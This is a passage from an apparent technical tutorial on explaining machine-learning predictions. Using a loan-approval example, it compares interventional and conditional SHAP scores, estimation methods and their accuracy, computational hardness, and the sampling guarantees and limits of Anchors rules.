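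Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference input, as in the last row. They prove that this version, Baseline Shapley, is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself. They also point out that a bank explaining a refused loan can choose a reference person who matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get a score of zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. They acknowledge that choosing a reference takes extra thought, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

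### When features depend on each other

So far, learning one feature has told us nothing about the others. With real data it usually does, and there are then two ways to fill in the unknown features. The interventional value function draws them without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of all the others. The conditional value function draws the others only from cases that match the applicant on $S$:

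$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Papers also call the first version "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". With independent features the two coincide.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that always agree. In a lending version, suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, and only they own their homes. A lender looks only at income and approves those with a high income. The output for an approved applicant is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 between income and home ownership.

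The interventional scores are 1/2 for income and 0 for home ownership, because changing the home-ownership entry never changes the output. The conditional scores are 1/4 each. If we know that the applicant owns a home, we also know that the income is high and the lender will approve, so home ownership gets all the credit in the order where it comes first. If the two features agreed for only 90% of applicants, the conditional scores would be 0.3 for income and 0.2 for home ownership.

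A second lender looks only at home ownership and makes the same decision as the first about every applicant who exists. The conditional scores are still 1/4 each, but the interventional scores swap, with 0 for income and 1/2 for home ownership. The interventional calculation distinguishes the two lenders by running them on a homeowner with a low income, though no such person exists. So the interventional scores describe which inputs the software uses, and the conditional scores describe which facts about a person reveal its decision.

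Less extreme cases work the same way. Suppose nobody with a high income has high debt, and the six remaining combinations are equally likely. For our original lender and applicant, the interventional scores are 0.39 for income, 0.14 for debt and −0.19 for the missing guarantor. The conditional scores are 0.43, 0.06 and −0.15. Debt's score falls by more than half because a high income already implies low debt.

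### Which value function should one use?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they then assumed that features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP with the interventional version in the first place. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which doesn't require knowing how, for example, income and home ownership affect each other. They wrote the paper partly to stop people from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

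Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional scores can break the axioms if we read them as statements about the model. A feature the model ignores is a dummy for the model, but it can still get a nonzero score because it isn't a dummy in the conditional game. Their linear model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still had nonzero conditional scores. Someone checking a model for discrimination could therefore wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

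They also report that the conditional scores of two models don't add up to the scores of the models' sum. This objection is weaker, because their example scores each model on only the features it uses. If all the models are scored on the same list of features, the conditional scores add up. The example instead shows that conditional scores depend on which features are on the list, including features the model ignores. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, saw this in a model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list, it received a share of the credit even though it wasn't an input to the model, and the other features' scores shrank.

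Aas and colleagues argue for the conditional version. Features in real data are rarely independent, and the conditional expectation is the best estimate of the model's output, by squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. They warn that ignoring dependence between features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

Experiments comparing conditional and interventional scores often treat one of the two as the correct answer. Aas and colleagues measure accuracy against the conditional scores, and their own method does better by that standard. Janzing and colleagues use linear models and compare each score with the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The interventional scores come closer to this target, but for a linear model the target is itself the interventional score.

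In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested Shapley scores on a problem where the correct answer was known independently. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In 1% of cases the first five features disagreed with the rest, and a model learned to flag these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. Interventional scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional scores failed far less often. Drawing features independently breaks the agreement between them, so the interventional calculation produces outliers even when the five unusual values are left out. This is good evidence that interventional scores can be badly wrong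 when a model's task is to detect how features fit together.

Frye and colleagues also trained a model to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, and then retrained it to hide its dependence on sex. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores remained similar. An auditor would learn something true from the zero about whether sex is an input, but could be misled about whether the predictions still track sex.

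Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, conclude that the choice depends on the use. In their first case, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and replaced them one by one with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly certain in advance because the model was linear, but it shows why an applicant who wants to change the model's output should prefer interventional scores.

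Their other case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional scores, because these share credit within the group. A researcher doing such a search cares about the biology, not about which gene the model happened to use. But switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the interventional scores, so changing the value function isn't the only remedy.

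For someone who wants to know how a lender's software treated their application, the interventional version seems the better default, though it becomes less trustworthy the more it relies on applicants who could not exist. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used open-source packages use it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, offer another option but use the interventional version by default. The terminology has not settled, however, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one. A report that says only "SHAP values" therefore doesn't specify which game the scores come from.

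*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem that Shapley values solve doesn't match their proposed uses, and advises against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### KernelSHAP

The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so software usually has to estimate the scores. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, does this with a regression like LIME's, but with the kernel that makes the fitted weights equal the Shapley values. There is one data point for each subset of features, and the scores minimise

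$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} k(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight $k(S)$ is infinite for the empty set and the full set. The first infinite weight forces the base value $\phi_0$ to equal the average output, and the second forces the base value plus the scores to equal the prediction, so the regression achieves local accuracy. The other weights make the solution match Shapley's average over orders. With many features, KernelSHAP samples subsets in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to the sample.

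For the lender, each of the six subsets of one or two features has a weight of 1/3. With the two constraints, an ordinary least-squares fit to the subsets' values again gives 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24.

Unlike LIME's kernel, which favours samples close to the instance, KernelSHAP's is symmetric. A subset that keeps only one feature counts as much as a subset that keeps all but one. With ten features, each of these has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Inputs that share almost nothing with the instance can therefore strongly influence the scores. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) stress in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, contrary to popular belief, Shapley values don't approximate the model near the instance.

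LIME uses its fitted line as a surrogate for the model, so a poor fit is a flaw, but KernelSHAP uses its line only to calculate an average. In the lender's case, KernelSHAP's line predicts an expected output of 29/24 when we know only income and debt. The true value is 1, and an approval rate can't exceed 1, but the scores are still exactly the Shapley values.

### When SHAP recovers the model

For one class of models, SHAP scores have a much more direct meaning. A model is additive if its output is a constant plus a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

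$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

The functions can have any shape, but no feature can change the effect of another. Consider what happens in the interventional game when we learn feature $j$. Before, the average of $f_j$ over the background counted towards the expected output, and now its actual value does. Nothing else changes, regardless of which features we already know. Every order therefore gives the same payment:

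$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

So the SHAP score is the feature's own function, shifted so that its average is zero. The shift is unavoidable because we could add 5 to one function and subtract 5 from another without changing the model.

Suppose a lender gives two points for high income, one for low debt and three for a guarantor, and that half of all applicants qualify for each. An applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor has Shapley values of +1, +1/2 and −3/2 for these features. The values add up to zero because the applicant has three points, the same as the average applicant. The Shapley value for income is +1 for applicants with high income and −1 for those with low income, and the difference equals the two points the lender gives for high income.

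Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional scores recover additive models in this way however strongly the features depend on each other. Conditional scores do so only if the features are independent. For example, the earlier lender that looks only at income is additive, but the conditional score for owning a home was still 1/4. This supports the interventional version without relying on any ideas about causation.

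They also tested the result by running KernelSHAP with its default settings on an additive model trained on census data. The estimated scores for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's true curve. Sampling can still make the scores inexact. *Shapley Values* (2025) studies estimators that sample in matched pairs. For an additive model, a method that samples orders of the features gets the exact scores from just one random order and its reverse, but the paired version of KernelSHAP has no such guarantee.

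Like most models, the lender's rule is not additive. With all eight combinations equally likely, the bonuses from Shapley's problem are −3/8 for the missing guarantor and 1/8 each for the other two features, the three pairs and the group of all three. Income's score of 7/24 is the sum of its own bonus of 1/8, half of the bonus for each of its two pairs, and a third of the bonus for the group of three. More than half of the score comes from interactions, but this can't be seen from the score alone. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) points out that, for independent features, these bonuses are the terms of a much older statistical method for splitting a function into separate effects and interactions.

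Bordt and von Luxburg note that a feature can even get a score of zero if its interactions cancel out. They propose reporting interactions separately, up to a size the user chooses. If the model has no larger interactions, the explanation recovers the model completely.

Comparing feature scores across many applicants can show whether a model is additive. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, observe that if each feature's score depends only on that feature's value, the model must be additive. They also prove an approximate version for a limited region, such as applicants similar to a given one. Suppose that, for each of the $d$ features, the variance of its score among applicants with the same value of that feature is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Then some additive model matches the real one in that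 region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. For ten features and a variance of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of at most 0.1 in the model's output.

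## How accurate are the computed SHAP scores?

The lender's SHAP scores in the previous section are exact, because three features have only eight subsets and we could work out the expected output for each. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, and Shapley's formula uses all of them. An exact method that treats the model as a black box must therefore evaluate about a million subsets for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Each evaluation is an average over background data, so 100 background examples mean 100 runs of the model per subset. With many features, exact scores are feasible only if the software can use the model's internal structure. Otherwise it has to sample, and the scores it reports are estimates.

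### Models with a shortcut

The best-known shortcut is TreeSHAP, which works on decision trees. Suppose the lender's model is a tree that checks for a guarantor first, then for high income, then for low debt, and the only background example is the person with low income, high debt and a guarantor. To compute the scores directly, we would run the tree for each subset $S$ on a mixture that takes the features in $S$ from our applicant and the rest from the background example. The mixture reaches the leaf "guarantor, approve" whenever $S$ leaves out the guarantor feature, and it reaches the other approving leaf only when $S$ contains all three features. The first leaf contributes −1 to the guarantor feature's score, and the second contributes 1/3 to each feature's score. The totals are 1/3 for income, 1/3 for debt and −2/3 for the guarantor, as in the earlier table, and we can find them without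 going through the subsets. With more background examples, we do the same for each and average the results.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, found a general criterion for when shortcuts exist. If the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction gives the average output. To get the scores from averages, they raise the probability that each feature has the applicant's value and compute the average again. If we raise it from 1/2 to 3/4 for the lender, the approval rate becomes 43/64. Eight times that is 43/8, the sum of all eight expected outputs in the previous section's table. Other probabilities give more equations, and solving them yields a separate total for each subset size. Doing this once with income fixed at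 "high" and once at "low" gives income's score. For $d$ yes-or-no features, this method uses $2d$ averages instead of going through $2^d$ subsets.

The average is easy to compute for some models. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a fast algorithm for computing SHAP scores on Boolean circuits with two properties. The inputs of an "and" must share no features, so that their probabilities multiply, and the inputs of an "or" must never be true together, so that their probabilities add. The lender's formula, $(\text{income} \wedge \text{debt}) \vee \text{guarantor}$, fails the second condition because some applicants satisfy both sides. If we add "no guarantor" to the first side, no applicant can satisfy both, and the approval rate is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8.

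That repair is easy for three features, but it has no efficient equivalent for large formulas. Arenas and colleagues show that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for formulas that join overlapping "and" terms with "or". This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Under standard assumptions, even a randomised algorithm can't efficiently get every score within a chosen percentage of its true value. This holds even if each term has at most two features and no negations, as in the lender's rule. Deciding which of two features has the higher score is also intractable for formulas without negations.

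Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores for logistic regression is #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns the model's weighted sum into a probability. SHAP scores for the weighted sum itself (the log-odds) are easy to compute because each input contributes to it separately.

With dependent features, the value function also matters. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the combinations. In this partial summary, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and "hard" means no algorithm achieves this under standard assumptions.

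| Model | Interventional, or a single reference input | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, distribution taken from a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | fast | fast | hard |
| Tree ensembles that return the label with the most votes | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | hard | hard | hard |

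Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the "hard" in the first row applies even to a model that returns one of its features unchanged. They also gave an example in which the original TreeSHAP algorithm, which was meant to compute conditional scores, got them wrong. Their hardness result implies that no fast algorithm can fix this. TreeSHAP can, however, compute exact scores for the interventional game.

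As the second row shows, the difficulty of computing SHAP scores for a forest depends on how it combines its trees. If it averages their outputs, linearity lets us average their scores too, but a majority vote isn't a sum. Marzouk and colleagues prove that voting ensembles are hard by encoding a logical formula in one. For a formula with $m$ clauses, they build one tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature is on. They then add $m-1$ trees that always vote no, so the ensemble outputs yes only if the extra feature is on and every clause is true. If all features are on in the instance and off in the reference input, the extra feature's score is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to compute the score would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

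How hard SHAP scores are to compute for a neural network seems to depend more on its width than its depth. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. For these networks, interventional scores are fast to compute if the width is bounded. They are hard to compute for wide networks, even with a constant number of layers, so the result gives no fast method for ordinary large networks.

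### Sampling orders

The simplest way to estimate the scores is to average over some of the orders in which we could learn the features. Castro, Gómez and Tejada published this method, now usually called permutation sampling, in 2009. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the value. The lender would draw rows at random from the table of six orders and average each column.

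Every row of that table sums to 3/8, so the estimated scores do too, even after a single draw. KernelSHAP's constraints have the same effect. So when reported scores add up to the prediction, that is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

For evidence of accuracy we can use Hoeffding's inequality again. If the model's output is a probability, each recorded change lies between −1 and 1. After $m$ random orders, the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ of a score satisfies

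$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

To get one score within 0.01 with 95% probability, we need the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. That requires $m \ge 2\ln(40)/0.01^2$, or about 74,000 orders. Getting within 0.001 would take 100 times as many.

The number of features doesn't appear in this formula, so sampling remains possible when there are too many features for exact computation. For models with few features, though, the bound requires more evaluations than exact computation does. Estimating one score takes two evaluations per order, or about 148,000 in total, while exact computation with 17 features takes only 131,072, one for each subset. By the same reasoning, estimating all 20 scores of a 20-feature model to within 0.01 simultaneously takes about 134,000 orders and 2.5 million evaluations, compared with about one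 million for exact scores.

In practice, far fewer orders are usually enough, because Hoeffding's inequality covers changes that range from −1 to 1, and actual changes usually vary less. In the lender's table, the changes for income all lie between 1/8 and 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.16. By the usual normal approximation, about 930 random orders would give the same accuracy.

None of this contradicts the hardness results, because the error here is absolute. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, explain why we shouldn't expect similar guarantees for relative error. Suppose the value function is 0 for every subset, except that it may be 1 for a single unknown subset. The scores are all 0 only if there is no such exception. An estimate that is always within a constant factor of the truth would therefore have to detect whether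 the exception exists, which takes about $2^d$ queries to a black box. Even if we have the model as a circuit, deciding whether the exception exists is NP-complete.

The scores in this argument are tiny. With 30 features and an exceptional subset of 15, each score is less than half a billionth above or below zero. An estimate of zero fails completely by the relative standard, but would do no harm to anyone reading the explanation. The hardness of comparing two scores matters more, because people read SHAP scores as a ranking. Sampling can separate two features whose scores clearly differ, but settling a near-tie can take an enormous number of queries.

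### Choosing better subsets

KernelSHAP's regression uses each evaluated subset to estimate all the scores at once. The software still has to decide which subsets to evaluate, and KernelSHAP's rule of sampling them in proportion to their kernel weights is a heuristic. Musco and Witter replace it with a standard tool from regression. The leverage of a data point measures how strongly the fit depends on that point, so points with high leverage are the ones we can least afford to miss. Calculating leverage normally requires going through all the points, but here they found a simple formula:

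$$\ell_S = \binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}$$

Each subset of size $s$ has leverage $1/\binom{d}{s}$, and there are $\binom{d}{s}$ of them, so every size has the same total leverage. Leverage SHAP can therefore pick a size between 1 and $d-1$ with equal probability and then a random subset of that size. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's rule picks a subset of size 1 about 25 times as often as one of size 50. Leverage SHAP also evaluates the complement of each subset it picks, avoids repeats, and reweights the sample so that the changed probabilities don't bias the fit.

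For a fixed chance of failure, the number of evaluations it needs grows like $d\log d + d/\varepsilon$. The estimates then satisfy

$$\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

The factor $\gamma$ measures how far the best linear fit is from the value function. It is zero for an additive game and about 0.64 for the lender's approval. On the four datasets where Musco and Witter could calculate it, $\gamma$ was below 1 for at least three quarters of the inputs.

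This is a probabilistic guarantee about the total error, so small scores can still be badly wrong. If $\varepsilon\gamma$ is 0.01, for example, the bound allows an error large enough to reverse the sign of any score whose square is less than 1% of the sum of squares.

To measure the improvement, Musco and Witter trained boosted trees on eight datasets, so that they could compute the true scores with TreeSHAP. Excluding settings where both methods were exact, Leverage SHAP's error averaged 50% of the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP software library, with ratios from about 5% to 75%. These are squared errors, so halving them brings a typical score only about 30% closer to the truth. On the Communities dataset, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.023 for KernelSHAP and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. After taking square roots, these errors are roughly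 15% and 12% of the overall size of the scores.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the tested version, which fixes the number of subsets of each size in advance. A variant where these numbers are random, as in the theorem, did about equally well.

### Why complements help

Pairing subsets with their complements cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more in the sample-size experiment. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If adding a feature raises the even part by some amount in one order, it lowers it by the same amount in the reverse order, so the two changes cancel. Paired sampling separates the two parts in the regression,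 so the even part no longer affects the estimates.

Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, fits boosted trees to the sampled values to find the most important interactions between features, then runs a regression that includes only odd terms. They compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared error of four estimators on three of the tasks. Errors are comparable only within a column, because the models' outputs have different scales.

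| Estimator | Image model, 16 features | NHANES, 79 features | Crime, 101 features | Average rank over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.00062 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000010 | 0.00024 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.000058 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but at least one other method beat it on each of the four tasks with fewer features.

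RegressionMSR also fits boosted trees to the sampled values, but it calculates the trees' exact Shapley values and then corrects for the difference between the trees and the real value function. Without a correction, such a method may converge to the wrong scores even with unlimited queries. The uncorrected version in this comparison had an error of 5.3 on the Crime task, about twice that of permutation sampling.

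### What a confidence interval covers

An explanation that gives income a score of 0.29 could also include an estimate of the sampling error. This is easy with permutation sampling, because the spread of the recorded changes gives an ordinary confidence interval. For the lender, sampling 1,000 orders would give about 0.29 ± 0.01. *Shapley Values* provides the theory for a similar interval with KernelSHAP by proving that the estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. It also checks this result on a four-feature example with known scores.

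*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* constructs confidence intervals for a feature's average absolute or squared score across a population. These averages are defined by the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not by a fitted model. Plugging a fitted model into the formula gives a biased estimate because flexible models don't approach the true relationship fast enough, so the method adds correction terms. An applicant can't use these intervals to judge the precision of their own score, which concerns one fitted model and one person.

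Even for one model and one person, the software may sample the background data as well as the subsets. If it uses 100 randomly chosen people to represent the lender's applicants, their approval rate will typically differ from the true 62.5% by about five percentage points, which introduces error into the scores. Reducing this error requires a larger background sample, because evaluating all eight subsets would only give the exact scores relative to those 100 people.

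The scores also depend on the choice of population and value function, which is separate from sampling error. Musco and Witter take the value function as given, so their bound holds for any choice, whether or not it was sensible. With all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, a million random orders would put income's score at 0.2917 ± 0.0003. If the background is instead the three kinds of applicant whom the lender refuses, the exact score is 0.50, far outside that interval.

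## Why can sampling not rule out a counterexample?

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule. Unlike a SHAP score, the rule makes definite predictions about other inputs, so it looks more like a guarantee than the output of LIME or SHAP. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue that users need to know which other inputs an explanation applies to. For example, LIME may give "not" a positive weight in one film review, and readers may wrongly expect the same in other reviews. The anchor for that review is clearer because it applies only to reviews that contain both "not" and "bad", which the model will almost always call positive.

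### How Anchors finds a rule

Recall that precision is how often the model repeats its prediction when a rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. The user chooses a target precision $\tau$ and an acceptable risk of error $\delta$. Anchors then looks for the rule $A$ that solves

$$\max_A \; \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

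Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. *MAnchors* (2025), a faster variant that reuses earlier rules, has the same objective. With 30 features there are over a billion possible rules, because a rule can include or omit each feature. Anchors therefore uses a beam search, which adds one condition at a time and keeps only the most precise rules (ten by default) after each step.

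For our approved applicant, with all eight combinations equally likely, the first step compares three rules. "Income is high" and "debt is low" each have a precision of 3/4, and "no guarantor" has 1/4, so none reaches the target. In the second step, "income is high and debt is low" has a precision of 1, while the other two pairs have 1/2. The first pair becomes the anchor, with a coverage of 1/4. The search stops there because a third condition would only lower the coverage. In this case, the anchor is the applicant's only abductive explanation.

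For larger models, Anchors has to estimate each rule's precision from samples. Drawing the same number for every rule would waste queries on rules with clearly low precision. Ribeiro and colleagues treat choosing which rules to sample as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine that pays out when the model repeats its original prediction on a sample.

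Anchors uses the KL-LUCB algorithm, which keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. In its simplest version, the algorithm repeatedly draws one more input for the rule with the highest estimate and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is at most $\varepsilon$ (0.1 by default) above the first rule's lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the first rule's precision is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. If the first rule's interval still contains the precision threshold $\tau$, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole interval lies above or below $\tau$.

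The default settings contain two different allowances of 5%. The first, set by $\delta$, is for unlucky samples, and it means that a rule whose precision is below the target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The second, set by $\tau$, is for the model's behaviour. Even if the test is right, the model may change its prediction for 5% of the inputs that satisfy the rule.

Neither allowance concerns the rule's length. Koriche and colleagues point out that the beam search is not guaranteed to find a short rule, and that a long enough rule always reaches the target precision. In a census example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a person a 57% probability of a high salary. The anchor needed nine conditions because almost any change to the person's data would have changed the prediction. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) argues for methods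 that also use only queries but guarantee both precision and conciseness.

### A thousand samples without an exception

Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no features and a rule fixes five of them. The other 25 can take $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, combinations. We draw 1,000 of these at random, with all of them equally likely, and the model repeats its prediction every time. If a share $p$ of the combinations are exceptions, the probability of missing them all is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper limit on the exception rate at 95% confidence. After $m$ draws without an exception, the limit is

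$$p \le 1-\delta^{1/m} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is roughly $3/m$.

| Samples without an exception | Upper limit on the exception rate | Exceptions this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 10 |

By this formula, 59 samples are enough to meet Anchors' default target, though its own confidence intervals may require more. Lowering the limit to less than one exception among all the combinations takes about 100 million draws, three times the number of combinations, because random draws can repeat.

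Showing that exceptions are rare takes far fewer samples than measuring a precision accurately. About 300 samples without an exception put the rate below 1%, but estimating an arbitrary precision to within one percentage point takes about 18,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) criticises both LIME and Anchors for choosing the number of samples heuristically. Its own method calculates the number from a tolerance and a confidence level that the user sets. The criticism seems only partly fair to Anchors, since its bandit procedure adapts the number of samples to the confidence required.

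### Rare in the sample, common in use

We could convert rates into numbers of exceptions here only because all combinations were equally likely. In general, sampling puts an upper bound on the total probability of the exceptions under the sampling distribution, which may be very different from how often they occur in practice.

The rule "if income is high, the lender approves" gains precision as the neighbourhood around our applicant narrows. If each feature changes with a probability of 3%, the rule's precision reaches 97%, so Anchors can return it without the condition on debt. But if 30% of the lender's real high-income applicants have high debt and no guarantor, the rule is wrong for 30% of the people it covers.

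If such a shift makes no input that satisfies the rule more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the sampling, the exception rate in use is at most $c$ times the sampled rate. With $c = 10$, the limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. If the sampling can never produce some inputs that occur in use, there is no such $c$, and the samples provide no evidence about those inputs. The bound also does not help against an opponent, who can choose the input. A fraudster who finds one of the 100,000 possible exceptions can submit it every time.

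Anchors' samplers leave gaps of this kind. For tables, Anchors keeps the values that the rule fixes and takes all the others together from a row of validation data. The borrowed values fit each other, but not necessarily the fixed ones, and a rule can't be tested on more different inputs than there are rows. For text, Anchors replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech, so every sample is as long as the original. The rule about "not" and "bad" has therefore never been tested on a longer review, such as one that ends "but I still hated it". For images, Anchors covers the parts outside the rule with another picture, which Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call quite unrealistic.

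Shrotri and colleagues let the user define the allowed inputs with logical constraints. They used a linear surrogate like LIME's to explain a model that predicts whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. Without constraints, some samples were contradictory, such as clients whom the bank had never contacted but whose record gave the time since the last contact. Excluding such samples replaced two of the five most important features.

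### Two models that give the same answers

Even if the queries come from the right distribution, they cannot guarantee that a rule has no counterexample unless they include every input the rule covers. Suppose an explainer queries a model $f$ and returns a rule, but never queries some input $z$ that satisfies the rule. Let $f'$ be a model that agrees with $f$ on every input except $z$, which it labels differently.

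Suppose the explainer now runs on $f'$ with the same random numbers. Its first query is the same as before, because it depends only on the instance and the random numbers. The answer is also the same, because the query isn't $z$. The second query depends only on the instance, the random numbers and the first answer, so it is also the same, and so on until the last query. The explainer therefore returns the same rule for both models, and $z$ is a counterexample to that rule for $f'$.

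This proof applies to every method that only queries the model, however cleverly it chooses its queries. A single query can prove a rule wrong, but to be certain that the rule has no exceptions, such a method has to query every input that satisfies it. That is easy for the lender, because only two kinds of applicant have high income and low debt, and one of them is the instance. The rule with 25 free features takes 33.5 million queries. A rule with 55 free features would take over 1,100 years to check at a million queries per second.

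An explainer can make a weaker claim, that a rule holds for every input in a given sample. Létoffé and colleagues describe such rules as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. The guarantee is worst-case, but it covers only the inputs in the sample. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) reports that checking such a rule takes time proportional to the size of the sample. Checking that a rule guarantees the prediction over the whole feature space is co-NP-complete, so under standard assumptions no efficient general method exists, even with full access to the model.

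### What extra knowledge can exclude

The proof needs $f'$ to be possible. If we know something about the model that excludes $f'$, far fewer queries may be enough.

A Lipschitz bound means that a model's scores for two inputs differ by at most a constant $C$ times the distance between them. If a lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, and its score changes by at most 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, then a score of 0.6 at one income guarantees approval for all incomes within £10,000 of it. Five such queries can cover every income from zero to £100,000. With ten such features, and a bound that depends on the largest change in any of them, the same grid takes $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, queries. Queries also cannot establish the bound itself, since an unqueried input could violate it. The bound would be useless for our original lender, because changing one yes-or-no feature can turn an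 approval into a refusal.

Knowing that the model is a shallow decision tree helps more. Suppose every decision takes at most eight yes-or-no tests. Any exception to a rule then reaches a leaf that depends on at most eight features, and every other input that satisfies the rule and reaches this leaf is also an exception. These exceptions make up at least $1/2^8$, or 1/256, of the inputs that satisfy the rule. If there is an exception, 1,000 uniform samples from those inputs will therefore miss every exception with a probability of at most $(255/256)^{1000}$, or about 2%. We could even be certain of finding one by choosing the queries so that, for any eight free features, every combination of their values occurs at least once.

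Most black boxes aren't small trees, but a small tree may still approximate one. Koriche and colleagues describe how Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) construct a short, high-precision rule from the path an instance takes through such a tree. The guarantee is for instances drawn at random, so it doesn't cover any particular applicant.

The logical solvers that compute abductive explanations can analyze all inputs at once if they have access to the classifier's weights. Researchers have also used these solvers to check the rules that Anchors returns.

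### Checking the rules exactly

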